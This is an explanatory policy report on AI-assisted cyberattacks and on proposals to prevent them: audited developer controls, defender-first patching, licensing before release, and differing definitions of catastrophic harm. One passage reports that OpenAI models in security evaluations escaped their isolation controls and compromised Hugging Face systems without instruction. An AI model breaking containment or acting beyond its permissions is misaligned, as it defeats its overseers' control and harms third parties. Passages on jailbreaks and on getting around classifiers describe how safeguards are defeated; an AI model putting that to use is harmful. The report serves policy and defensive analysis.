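# Catastrophic AI Misuse in Cyber Operations and the Case for Audited Controls

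## Cyber operations, AI misuse and audits: the basic terms

A cyber operation is a planned effort to enter or interfere with someone else's computer systems. Criminals run them for money, and states run them for espionage or sabotage. Companies also hire specialists to run them against their own networks to find weak points. General-purpose AI models can now do part of this work, because intruders need many of the same skills as programmers who look for faults in software. Catastrophic misuse here means deliberately using such a model to carry out an attack that causes very large harm. Under one proposal for preventing it, the companies that develop the most capable models would adopt security controls against misuse and let independent auditors verify them. The proposal uses terms from both network defence and auditing.

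### The stages of a cyber operation

An intruder might want to stop deliveries at a furniture distributor that keeps its orders in a database. The intruder begins with reconnaissance, reading the company's website and job advertisements to learn who works there and what software they use. The next step is entry, perhaps through a clerk who types a password into a fake login page, or through an internet-facing server that runs old software with a known fault. With the clerk's password, the intruder can read email and enter orders but cannot shut anything down. The intruder therefore looks for a way to gain privileges, meaning an administrator's permissions, and then moves through the network from the clerk's computer to the machine that holds the database. The operation has its effect on the target when the intruder locks the database and deliveries stop. Until then, the company has suffered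 little visible harm and can still stop the operation.

The old server in this example has a vulnerability. NIST, the US government's standards institute, most often defines the term in its glossary entry *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit. A help desk's practice of resetting passwords for anyone who calls is therefore a vulnerability too. An exploit is a technique or piece of code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a fix for one. NIST calls it a "repair job" and says it is the immediate solution, but not necessarily the best one.

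A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)*, a trade-press explainer, distinguishes the flaw from the exploit that uses it and from the attack itself, and calls a flaw that has become public an n-day. A distributor can usually patch an n-day but may be slow to do so, and the announcement that warns the distributor also informs intruders.

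Defenders call the whole sequence a kill chain, a term from military targeting. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, applied the term to computer intrusions and set out seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (packaging an exploit with software that will give the intruder control), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (opening a channel through which the intruder directs the compromised machine) and actions on objectives. The number of stages is a matter of convention. Highland Council's leaflet for the public, *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, uses four. The ATT&CK matrix, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, has fourteen headings, including privilege escalation and lateral movement, the two middle steps at the furniture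 distributor.

An intruder has to succeed at every stage of the chain, so a defender who stops any one stage stops the attack. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the group had a zero-day exploit that the defenders had no answer to, but the attack failed because they blocked its delivery. In March the group repackaged the exploit and delivered it by a new route. This got past the earlier defences, but the defenders had learned from December and had another measure in place that worked. By June they had defences at every stage from weaponization to command and control. The argument depends on intruders reusing tools, which they do because making new ones for each attempt is expensive, and on defenders recognising those tools. It would be weaker if new tools became cheap to make.

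### Where AI can help an attacker

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) are also mainly concerned that AI could reduce the time, money or rare skill needed for the stages of an attack that used to demand them. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded cases in which people used AI in cyberattacks or tried to. The cases span all stages of an attack. During reconnaissance, attackers asked models about a target's infrastructure and about published vulnerabilities. They also had models alter malicious code, invent company profiles and make fraudulent business emails more persuasive. Once inside a network, they asked for commands that administrators use, and at the end they used AI to pick out sensitive documents from large stores of files.

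Such a record shows where attackers sought help, but not how much the help was worth. That depends on whether the help came at what Rodriguez and colleagues call a bottleneck, a stage that presents an attacker with serious hurdles. Help with writing one plausible email saves an attacker little time, but help with discovering a zero-day could save much more because that work can take an expert months.

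Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with an AI system compared with other available tools, such as search engines, which already help a good deal. Capability uplift lets people attempt attacks they could not have managed before, while throughput uplift lets them attack faster or more often. Rodriguez and colleagues treat autonomous systems as a separate source of risk. The test scores in their paper are for a model from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, but these distinctions do not depend on the scores.

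The same abilities help defenders, since a model that finds a vulnerability can help someone patch it as well as exploit it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, makes this point at the outset. Abilities that serve both purposes are called dual use, and they are the reason a developer cannot simply refuse every question about security.

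An AI system can take part in an operation as an adviser or as an agent. With an adviser, the intruder at the furniture distributor describes an error message, reads the explanation and types the next command. The attack moves at the intruder's pace, and the intruder has to understand enough to ask the right question and apply the answer. An agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. It runs a command, reads the result and selects the next one, and the person may contribute little beyond the goal. The Frontier Model Forum observes that operators' expertise and availability limit the attacks people carry out with AI assistance, whereas a fully autonomous system could work around the clock against many targets at once. In mixed arrangements, an agent does most of the steps and a person intervenes when it gets stuck. The thresholds at which developers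 promise stronger measures mostly concern substantial help to people with little expertise and attacks that need no human intervention.

### Misuse and unintended behaviour

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. If someone directs an agent to lock the distributor's database, that is misuse, even if the person never learns which commands the agent ran. If the distributor's own staff ask an agent to clear out old files and it deletes the database, the loss may be identical, but it isn't misuse because nobody intended it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, puts intentional misuse and unintended system behaviour in separate risk categories. It also has categories for information security, which covers the theft of a model, and for harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as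 addiction.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the distributor hires a security tester, who points an agent at the company's network, and the agent goes on to enter a supplier's network. The tester never asked for this, so it counts as unintended behaviour, though to the supplier it will look like an ordinary intrusion. Model theft can involve two categories, because the theft is a failure of information security and the thief can then misuse the model without the developer's controls.

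Misuse and unintended behaviour require different remedies. To prevent misuse, a developer has to find out what users are trying to do, and sometimes who they are. Unintended behaviour can occur even when the user is honest, so the developer has to constrain the agent itself. A few measures, such as logging every command an agent runs, help with both.

### Controls

To security auditors, a control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, and they sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops the event, for example when the distributor installs patches promptly and requires a second proof of identity at login. A detective control reveals it, such as an alert that goes off when a clerk's account opens the administrators' tools at three in the morning. A corrective control limits and repairs the damage, for example by closing the stolen account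 and restoring the database from a backup. Hutchins and colleagues divide network defence more finely, into detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software can detect an exploit, a patch can deny it altogether, and memory protection can disrupt it after it has started.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a proposal from the policy institute IAPS, applied this vocabulary to AI developers and recommended that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum draw up a detailed catalogue of controls for them. The kinds of control carry over fairly well. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is preventive, as is trusted access, which gives vetted users, usually defenders, cyber capabilities withheld from the public. A classifier is a model that reads requests, outputs or internal activations and flags or blocks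 those that appear harmful. It is preventive when it blocks an answer and detective when it only flags the exchange for human review. Suspending the account and warning the likely victim are corrective. Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own machines. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it.

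### Evaluations, audits and certificates

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how well a safeguard holds. If a developer claims that its classifier blocks requests for help with attacks, an evaluator might send several thousand sample requests and report what share the classifier caught. Red-teaming is more open-ended, with experts trying whatever they think might get past the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts this reliance on experts' creativity with the fixed tasks of a standard benchmark. One successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, but a week of failed attempts does much less to show that there is none, because the next team may be better or have more time.

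In an audit, an independent party examines evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The auditor may rely on evaluations and red-team reports, but will also want to know who ran them, on which version of the classifier, and whether the classifier covers every route by which customers reach the model. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" only for confirming that a specific claim is true. Frontier AI auditing, as they define it, combines verification with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, and the auditor would have deep access to non-public information. An audit's assurance level is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, given that access and the claims the auditor took on trust.

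Attestation and certification are ways of reporting an audit's conclusion to outsiders. In a typical attestation, a company's management makes a statement about its controls, and an independent accountant examines it and issues a report with an opinion on it. In certification, an outside body checks an organisation against a published standard and, if the organisation passes, issues a certificate that lasts for a fixed term. An attestation report usually shows what the accountant tested and any exceptions found, while a certificate on its own shows little more than that the organisation passed. Among the common security audits, SOC 2 is an attestation and ISO 27001 is a certification.

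Whatever form an audit takes, the auditor can assess two things about a control. Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its objective if it ran as described. Operating effectiveness is whether it did run as described throughout a stated period. For example, the distributor's rule is that the personnel office reports every employee's departure the same day and the IT department closes the account within 24 hours. To judge the design, the auditor checks whether the rule covers the warehouse system, which has its own passwords, and temporary staff, who are on an agency's payroll and never appear in the personnel records. If the rule omits either, some former workers could still log in even if the distributor followed it perfectly all year.

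To judge how the control operated, the auditor samples the list of everyone who left between January and June, compares each leaving date with the time the system recorded the account's closure, and reports any late closures. A careful auditor gets the list from payroll, because a list the IT department compiled from its own tickets would omit every departure that nobody reported, and the sample would look clean. Brundage and colleagues describe the same difficulty at the scale of an AI company as the completeness problem: the auditor has to confirm that the company has disclosed all the relevant systems, training runs and governance processes.

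A closed account stays closed unless someone reopens it, so evidence that this control ran is nearly evidence that it worked. But a classifier may run on every request for a year and still miss a harmful one, because the person who wrote that request was trying to get past it. A clean finding on operating effectiveness therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the classifier is well designed, and the auditor has to use evaluations and red-teaming to assess that.

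### The claims behind the proposal

The case for audited controls rests on four claims: AI misuse in cyber operations can cause catastrophic harm, developers' controls reduce that harm, an auditor can verify that reduction, and verification changes what developers do.

A critic can reject any step of this argument. Someone who thinks AI leaves the hardest stages of an attack as hard as before will see the controls as a guard against ordinary crime, which may be worth having but is not what the proposal promises. Others accept the danger but expect attackers to switch to a model without controls. A critic could also grant that the controls work but doubt that an outsider could ever confirm it.

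Brundage and colleagues write that the prospect of independent review may encourage companies to invest earlier in stronger safeguards. They point to pre-release tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found problems that developers then fixed. Those cases show developers acting on test results, but they are weaker evidence that a developer who expects an audit will build better controls beforehand. Brundage and colleagues also write that the effect could fail if audits become a checkbox exercise, or if their cost puts developers that undergo them at a disadvantage to those that do not.

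The last claim can hold in part even where the auditor's powers are limited. A developer may keep its controls in order because an auditor might notice a lapse, much as taxpayers keep receipts even though few returns are inspected. But this incentive applies to what the auditor checks. If auditors can confirm that a classifier ran but can't tell whether it would stop a determined attacker, developers have a reason to keep it running and little added reason to make it effective.

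## Four views on how to prevent catastrophic misuse

People who accept that AI models help intruders disagree about where to focus prevention. Some want outsiders to check the developers' safeguards. Others would first secure the systems that intruders attack, and others would let a public authority keep dangerous models off the market. Critics doubt that any of these measures would work as promised. Most of the proposals date from 2026, and several come from companies that the rules would bind or from organisations that could carry out the audits.

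### Audited controls

If a developer says its classifier stops requests for help with attacks, a hospital or an insurer can check the claim only by knowing which requests the classifier flags, how often it misses one, and what happens to an account after a warning. Attackers could also read those details if the developer published them, so even a well-meaning developer can't be fully transparent. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have good reason to keep much of this information confidential. They add that developers may publish less of it as criminals and states misuse AI more, because attackers could use the details to break the safeguards.

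Without an outside check, the public has to take the company's word, and Brundage and colleagues think people are right to be wary of companies "checking their own homework". Dishonesty is only part of their concern. A developer wants to build the most capable model and launch it early, but it also decides when a model is too risky to launch. Managers can press a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off before a deadline. Even without this pressure, members of a close-knit team may keep doubts to themselves that an outside auditor is freer to raise.

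Dean Ball, one of Brundage's co-authors, compares the problem to company accounts in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. If the law made Walmart report its income but nobody audited the figure, investors would have little reason to believe it. In his view, people trust published accounts far more because auditors exist than because the law requires disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, adopts the same principle, "trust but verify", without supporting or opposing any bill.

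An auditor who works with several developers can also compare them. Brundage and colleagues expect such auditors to notice patterns and pass on safeguards that work, so that less experienced developers learn from the others before they face the same problem.

Supporters of audits also make a commercial argument. A careless developer can now make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safeguards. Audits would let buyers tell the two apart, and would give insurers, some of whom now exclude harm from AI altogether, the information they need to price a policy. This argument is weaker for catastrophic misuse than for ordinary faults. A bank that buys a model cares whether it makes mistakes in the bank's own work, but has much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to attack a water company, because the water company and its customers would bear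 the loss. Buyers alone will probably not pay for that protection, so insurers, courts or legislators would have to provide the rest of the incentive.

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do the auditing, so that safety does not depend entirely on governments' ability to recruit experts. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. They do not propose audits as a substitute for regulation, because auditors need standards to check companies against. They also acknowledge that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, and that the most demanding kind of audit, which could rule out deception by the company, is not yet feasible. Many of them have first-hand knowledge of the work because they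 are employed by organisations that already assess AI systems or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and some of these employers would gain if demand for audits grew.

### Defenders first

A company can also start by helping the likely victims defend themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, centers on a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage they may later lose. Models can now find weaknesses in software faster than people can. OpenAI expects advanced offensive capabilities to become widely available, and attackers won't be able to use the weaknesses that defenders repair before then.

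Controls on the best models would not remove the need to hurry. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in April that "even capable mid-tier systems can provide meaningful operational advantage" to malicious groups, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). If she is right, an attacker refused by one company can still do a good deal of damage with a weaker model from elsewhere.

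The blueprint would have governments require everyone who develops, hosts, deploys or uses AI models to secure the systems they control. It also calls for work on decades-old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and too little money for maintenance and recovery. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gives the example of forgotten permissions, which let an account open files that its owner no longer needs. Defenders can use AI to find such gaps, Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window*, but "they need to move now". The argument has support outside the AI companies. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. It also calls for the federal government to help decide which vulnerabilities to address first.

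Unlike controls on a model, repairs work whatever tools an intruder uses. Once the furniture distributor has patched its old server, nobody can exploit that fault, whether with a commercial model, a downloaded one or no AI at all. The patch works equally well against an agent that nobody told to attack. OpenAI describes such a case from its own security evaluations, in which its models escaped the controls isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

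There is some evidence that the method finds real faults. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used the company's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and that fixes are available for all four. ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' emergency response team, also described using several companies' models to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible faults and confirmed 95% of them. CERT Polska, the Polish counterpart, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik router software. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed.

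By this account, maintainers who check the models' reports will not waste most of their time on false alarms. It is harder to tell whether defenders are gaining on attackers. A fix protects a router only after the owner installs it, and the count of confirmed faults does not show how many others remain. OpenAI, which supplies these tools, also chose which results to present.

Supporters of this approach still have to decide who gets the most capable models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) is subtitled as a plan for "democratizing" AI-powered defence, which Help Net Security contrasted with Anthropic's preference for tighter control. OpenAI argues on the page for Daybreak, its programme for defenders, that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Daybreak is still a form of trusted access, because it serves approved defenders. The companies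 differ over how many people to admit and how quickly.

Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, makes a limited case for open-weight models, which would remove the provider as gatekeeper. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), he points out that anyone who uses a hosted model has to trust its provider with their data. A model on the user's own machines is somewhat safer, although one from an untrustworthy maker may still behave maliciously. He therefore thinks it is critical that trusted providers develop open-weight models as well as hosted ones.

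With an open model, a hospital could search its own software for faults without showing an outside company what it found, and no company or government could cut off its access halfway through the work. Attackers would have the same freedom. Rescorla says open models have no effective constraints on their behaviour and are already powerful enough for many purposes. He wants defenders to have suppliers they can trust, which is a narrower aim than making every capable model public.

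Time is the main difficulty for a defenders-first policy. Rescorla thinks the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time, despite progress in using AI to secure software. A model may find a fault in an afternoon, but somebody still has to write the fix, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine. A large bank has staff for this, but a small water company may have only one person, who also has other IT work to do.

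### Permission before release

A company can launch its model even after an audit with bad results. Supporters of licensing want someone to have the power to block such a launch.

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) is the best-known statement of this position. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that AI now advances much faster than legislators can act. His company had previously supported measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, but he now writes that "these are not enough". He wants the government to test and audit the most capable models much as it does aircraft. The release of any model that falls short should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety" (quoted in Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). His evidence comes largely from cybersecurity, where Anthropic's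 Claude Mythos Preview had persuaded him that such models endanger the financial system and critical infrastructure.

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or withdraw it after release.

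The evaluators could publicly disagree with the company, and fines would depend on its worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. Government agencies or accredited independent bodies could do the testing, according to Goel's *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma*.

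The size limits keep the burden off small companies, but they would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model. Anthropic expects that training such a model will take less computing power over time. It proposes reviewing the limits every year and eventually moving to thresholds based on what a model can do.

By November, Amodei had widened his programme. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including testing and auditing, risk assessments, limits on the speed of AI development, and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with them. He supports audits and objects only that an audit without the power to stop a release is too weak.

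In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Mike Sexton (2026) argues that the US government already stops models, but without a proper procedure. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had changed. It had treated GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that Sexton considers similarly capable, very differently. He thinks a developer's relationship with the White House should not decide whether a model is cleared, and that the public cannot trust a clearance if that relationship might have decided it.

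Sexton would require a review before every release of a frontier model in the United States. Decisions to block a model would expire after a set time and be as reversible as possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would receive new models first. His plan includes a government veto, since he writes that a model that fails its review should not reach the public. He denies that he wants to hand the government a "standing veto" and says it already has one. Under his plan, however, officials would have to base a veto on evidence and explain it.

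He sees two ways to organise the review. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now tests models that developers submit voluntarily, could make the decision itself. It has easier access to classified information, but its $15 million budget is far too small, and he asks for at least $100 million a year. A government agency may also be slow or open to political pressure. Alternatively, the government could license private auditors called independent verification organisations. They would be more independent of the White House, but the developers would pay them, and Sexton warns that a poor design could turn them into "rubber stamps".

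The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would rely on private auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide, before release, whether a model is fit to be released. If an auditor reported nothing, that would not mean the auditor had judged the model safe.

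OpenAI's federal policy framework of June 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, also supports a compulsory test before release, but differs on what follows a failure. In a commentary on the framework, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) points out that "the evaluator cannot block deployment". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could deploy without a result. Khan concludes that the test would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them.

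The power to block a model's release has limits. Sexton describes a finding that a model is safe as "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and someone may discover a new jailbreak the week after approval. An agency can order a company to withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot recall an open-weight model after release.

### Doubts about the danger, the controls and the audits

The critics have no common plan, and someone who distrusts the audits may still be quite sure of the danger. The danger itself is also open to question. Even Sexton, who says that the capabilities are real, writes that the catastrophic effects "are still theoretical as of this writing". A sceptic can add that an intruder who gets into a company's network is still a long way from causing a catastrophe. The attack would have to reach systems on which many people depend, and keep them out of action while engineers worked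 to restore them. But the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about models that are only months old.

Khan and Rescorla, who criticise the proposals in most detail, doubt them for other reasons. One of Khan's concerns is that OpenAI's framework uses the term "severe risk" in its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability but never defines it. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and Khan observes that four years later there is still no settled definition of the incidents it covers. Auditors would face the same problem, because without a definition two of them could examine the same evidence, disagree about whether the company had passed, and both be right.

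Khan's criticism is as much about the order of the work as about the idea of an audit. Khan writes that there is no agreed method for evaluating even cyber capability, and that OpenAI's remedy is for CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it will measure. The framework would also override state laws on AI safety. If Congress did that before the standards and assessors existed, neither the state rules nor a working federal replacement would be in force for a time.

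Rescorla doubts the controls, writing that "it is not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users." He accepts that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but describes a continuing arms race between those who build them and those who get around them. A skilled user can also always switch to an open model. He concludes that policy should focus on the effects of misuse, which for cyberattacks means strengthening defences.

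His account of how models work also suggests that testing has limits. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, so its behaviour is largely predictable. A model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can reliably predict how it will respond to a new request, even one much like a request it has already handled. A safeguard that passed every test last month might fail tomorrow when a request is worded slightly differently.

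But Rescorla's conclusion applies to sophisticated users. Supporters of controls can reply that skilled attackers were dangerous before AI, and that the new risk comes from people who could not have carried out an attack alone. Safeguards that stop most of those people would be useful even though an expert can defeat them. Whether such safeguards are enough depends on who would carry out a catastrophic attack.

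Another objection is that audits would become a formality. Under OpenAI's proposal, each large developer would hire an independent auditor once a year to check its compliance with the safety requirements. As Khan reads the proposal, the auditor would check whether the company had followed a safety framework that the company wrote itself. The company would also write the public report about the framework and decide what to leave out as confidential. A company could therefore pass the audit by following an undemanding framework. Khan would have companies file an unredacted version of the report with a regulator, who could check that nothing important had been left out. Khan also suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers to examine, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry.

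Supporters of audits share part of this worry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, so that audits do more than confirm the company's preferred tests. That would answer Khan's objection if the company paying the auditor could not replace it with a more agreeable one. They propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

### Where the views are compatible

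Many proponents hold more than one of these views. Amodei wants audits and a power to block releases, and The Indian Express notes that half of Anthropic's framework concerns society's resilience to biological and cyber threats, whether or not they involve AI. OpenAI puts defenders first but also accepts annual audits and mandatory evaluations. Rescorla doubts the controls, and so favours work on defence.

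Stronger defences attract the widest agreement. In an open letter published in August 2026, OpenAI asked every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority and repair its most dangerous weaknesses. It also asked governments and AI companies to provide tools, money and practical help, especially to critical infrastructure operators with small budgets. Microsoft and Google were among the signatories, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI*. The letter is easy to agree to because it imposes no duty on anyone who signs it.

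Audits and permission can also be combined. An agency deciding whether a model may be released needs evidence about its safeguards, which an auditor can gather. The auditor's report would then have consequences that a voluntary report lacks. Those consequences would also give the developer a stronger motive to influence the auditor, so the rules on independence would matter more.

Other combinations require trade-offs. If the defender's window is short, delaying a model by three months for review also leaves defenders three months less to find and fix faults with it. Sexton proposes giving trusted defenders access first. This helps a power company with a security department, but does little for a small software project whose volunteers nobody has vetted. Releasing capable open-weight models would reach those volunteers, but it conflicts with any plan that depends on being able to withdraw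 a model.

### Where they part

People will accept more intrusion if the likely harm is greater. If the worst realistic attack is a more expensive version of the ransomware that companies already suffer, audits and better defences may be a proportionate response, and few legislators would give an agency power over every major release. If an attack could kill many people, even a small chance that a developer's safeguards will fail is hard to tolerate. The case for requiring permission before release depends more on the size of the harm than the case for repairing old software does, because those repairs are worth their cost for preventing ordinary crime alone.

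Opinions differ more on the strength of controls. Amodei writes that the risks from AI cannot fall to zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Rescorla thinks safeguards cannot stop the users who are best equipped to cause harm. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, since Amodei is considering everything a developer and a society might do, while Rescorla is considering the model's own safeguards. But a government with a limited budget would spend it differently depending on which of them it believed.

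Even a strong control may be hard to verify, as *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the hidden assumptions in AI evaluations, explains. Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power company, so they give it a substitute task, such as breaking into a practice network. Their conclusion holds only if the substitute is a good measure of the model's ability to carry out the real attack, and only if they have thought of every route an attacker might find. According to the paper, evaluators may be able to justify the second assumption for misuse, but would probably struggle to do so where the attacker has the resources of a state. Brundage and colleagues hope that research will make much deeper audits possible. Better access would let an auditor catch a company that hid a failed test, but would not by itself reveal a method of attack that neither the company nor the auditor had imagined.

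The spread of models without controls weakens all the proposals. Brundage and colleagues designed their audits for models whose developers keep the weights to themselves, and say that only part of the scheme applies to open-weight models. Blocking a release in the United States does not remove a comparable model already published elsewhere. The spread weakens defenders-first policies least, because a patch protects a server from the exploit it fixes whichever model the attacker uses. But defenders need time to install the patch, and controls on the leading models could give them that time even if attackers would eventually find another model. How much time they would gain depends on how far the uncontrolled models lag behind the leading ones.

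## How much damage counts as catastrophic

California law can treat a single AI-driven attack as catastrophic if it causes $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's safety policy sets the figure at hundreds of billions. An auditor using the lower figure would have to consider many attacks that an auditor using the higher one could ignore, so the two might reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

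### The definitions in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy the company uses to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explains that it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, gave the same dollar figure but no number for deaths, only "many individuals."

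OpenAI has a second, much lower figure for complying with the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe harm that includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges in that document that it and the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. When OpenAI published the newer framework in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework may not last in its present form, because OpenAI was rewriting it in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

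The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI's summary mentions only deaths, but the Act counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet its threshold. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments have since brought it closer to California's law, so the original figures may not match the version that takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a category for cyber offence but sets no numerical threshold for it.

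Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* refers to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" without giving a figure for either. The table takes its wording for Anthropic and Google DeepMind from the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its members' cyber thresholds, which was accurate in January 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Money | Kind of event |
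|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Severe harm from any capability the company tracks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion of property damage or losses | A single incident to which a model materially contributes |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident; a cyberattack counts if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
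| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems |
| Meta | "Large-scale casualties" | "Significant financial loss" | Cheaper or easier attacks, automated use of zero-days, mass fraud |
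| Anthropic, January 2026 | No figure in the cyber threshold | No figure in the cyber threshold | Sophisticated, destructive attacks that a model significantly enhances or automates |
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | "Severe scale" | "Severe scale" | High-impact attacks for which a model gives sufficient uplift |

The larger of OpenAI's two sums is at least 200 times the smaller. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that Britain's National Risk Register defines a national catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, a financial threshold between OpenAI's two sums. The US emergency agency FEMA gives no figure, only the description "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption". The Forum found no standard figure among developers and offered tens of billions of dollars as a guide. The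 larger sum from OpenAI, a Forum member, is about ten times that.

The sums also measure different things. If a cyberattack shuts a car factory for a month, the lost output is economic damage, but the factory and its machines are undamaged. California counts damage to or loss of property. The Act includes intangible property, so destroyed data could qualify, but lost sales are harder to include. Because much of the cost of a cyberattack comes from interrupted business, an attack could cost well over $1 billion and still fall short of the California figure.

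### Attacks that a person directs

SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An intruder who asks a model for advice and types each command himself is outside that clause, however much damage he does. If he gives an agent a target's name and leaves it to run unsupervised, the attack probably falls within the clause. The Act does not define how much attention is "meaningful", so it is unclear whether the clause covers an intruder who checks on the agent twice a day and approves its plan.

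The Act is broader for weapons of mass destruction, where it covers a model that gives a person expert-level assistance. Its cyberattack clause covers only autonomous attacks, which leaves out much misuse. A developer could meet California's definition with thresholds for autonomous attacks and none for helping a novice. As agents take over more of the work, the clause will cover more attacks, but not those in which the attacker closely supervises the agent.

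The EU Code fills part of this gap because its cyber category includes lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors. OpenAI's governance framework, which has to satisfy both jurisdictions, uses nearly the same words.

### Four kinds of threshold

A developer needs a way to check, before release, whether its model could contribute to a billion-dollar loss. The Frontier Model Forum describes four options.

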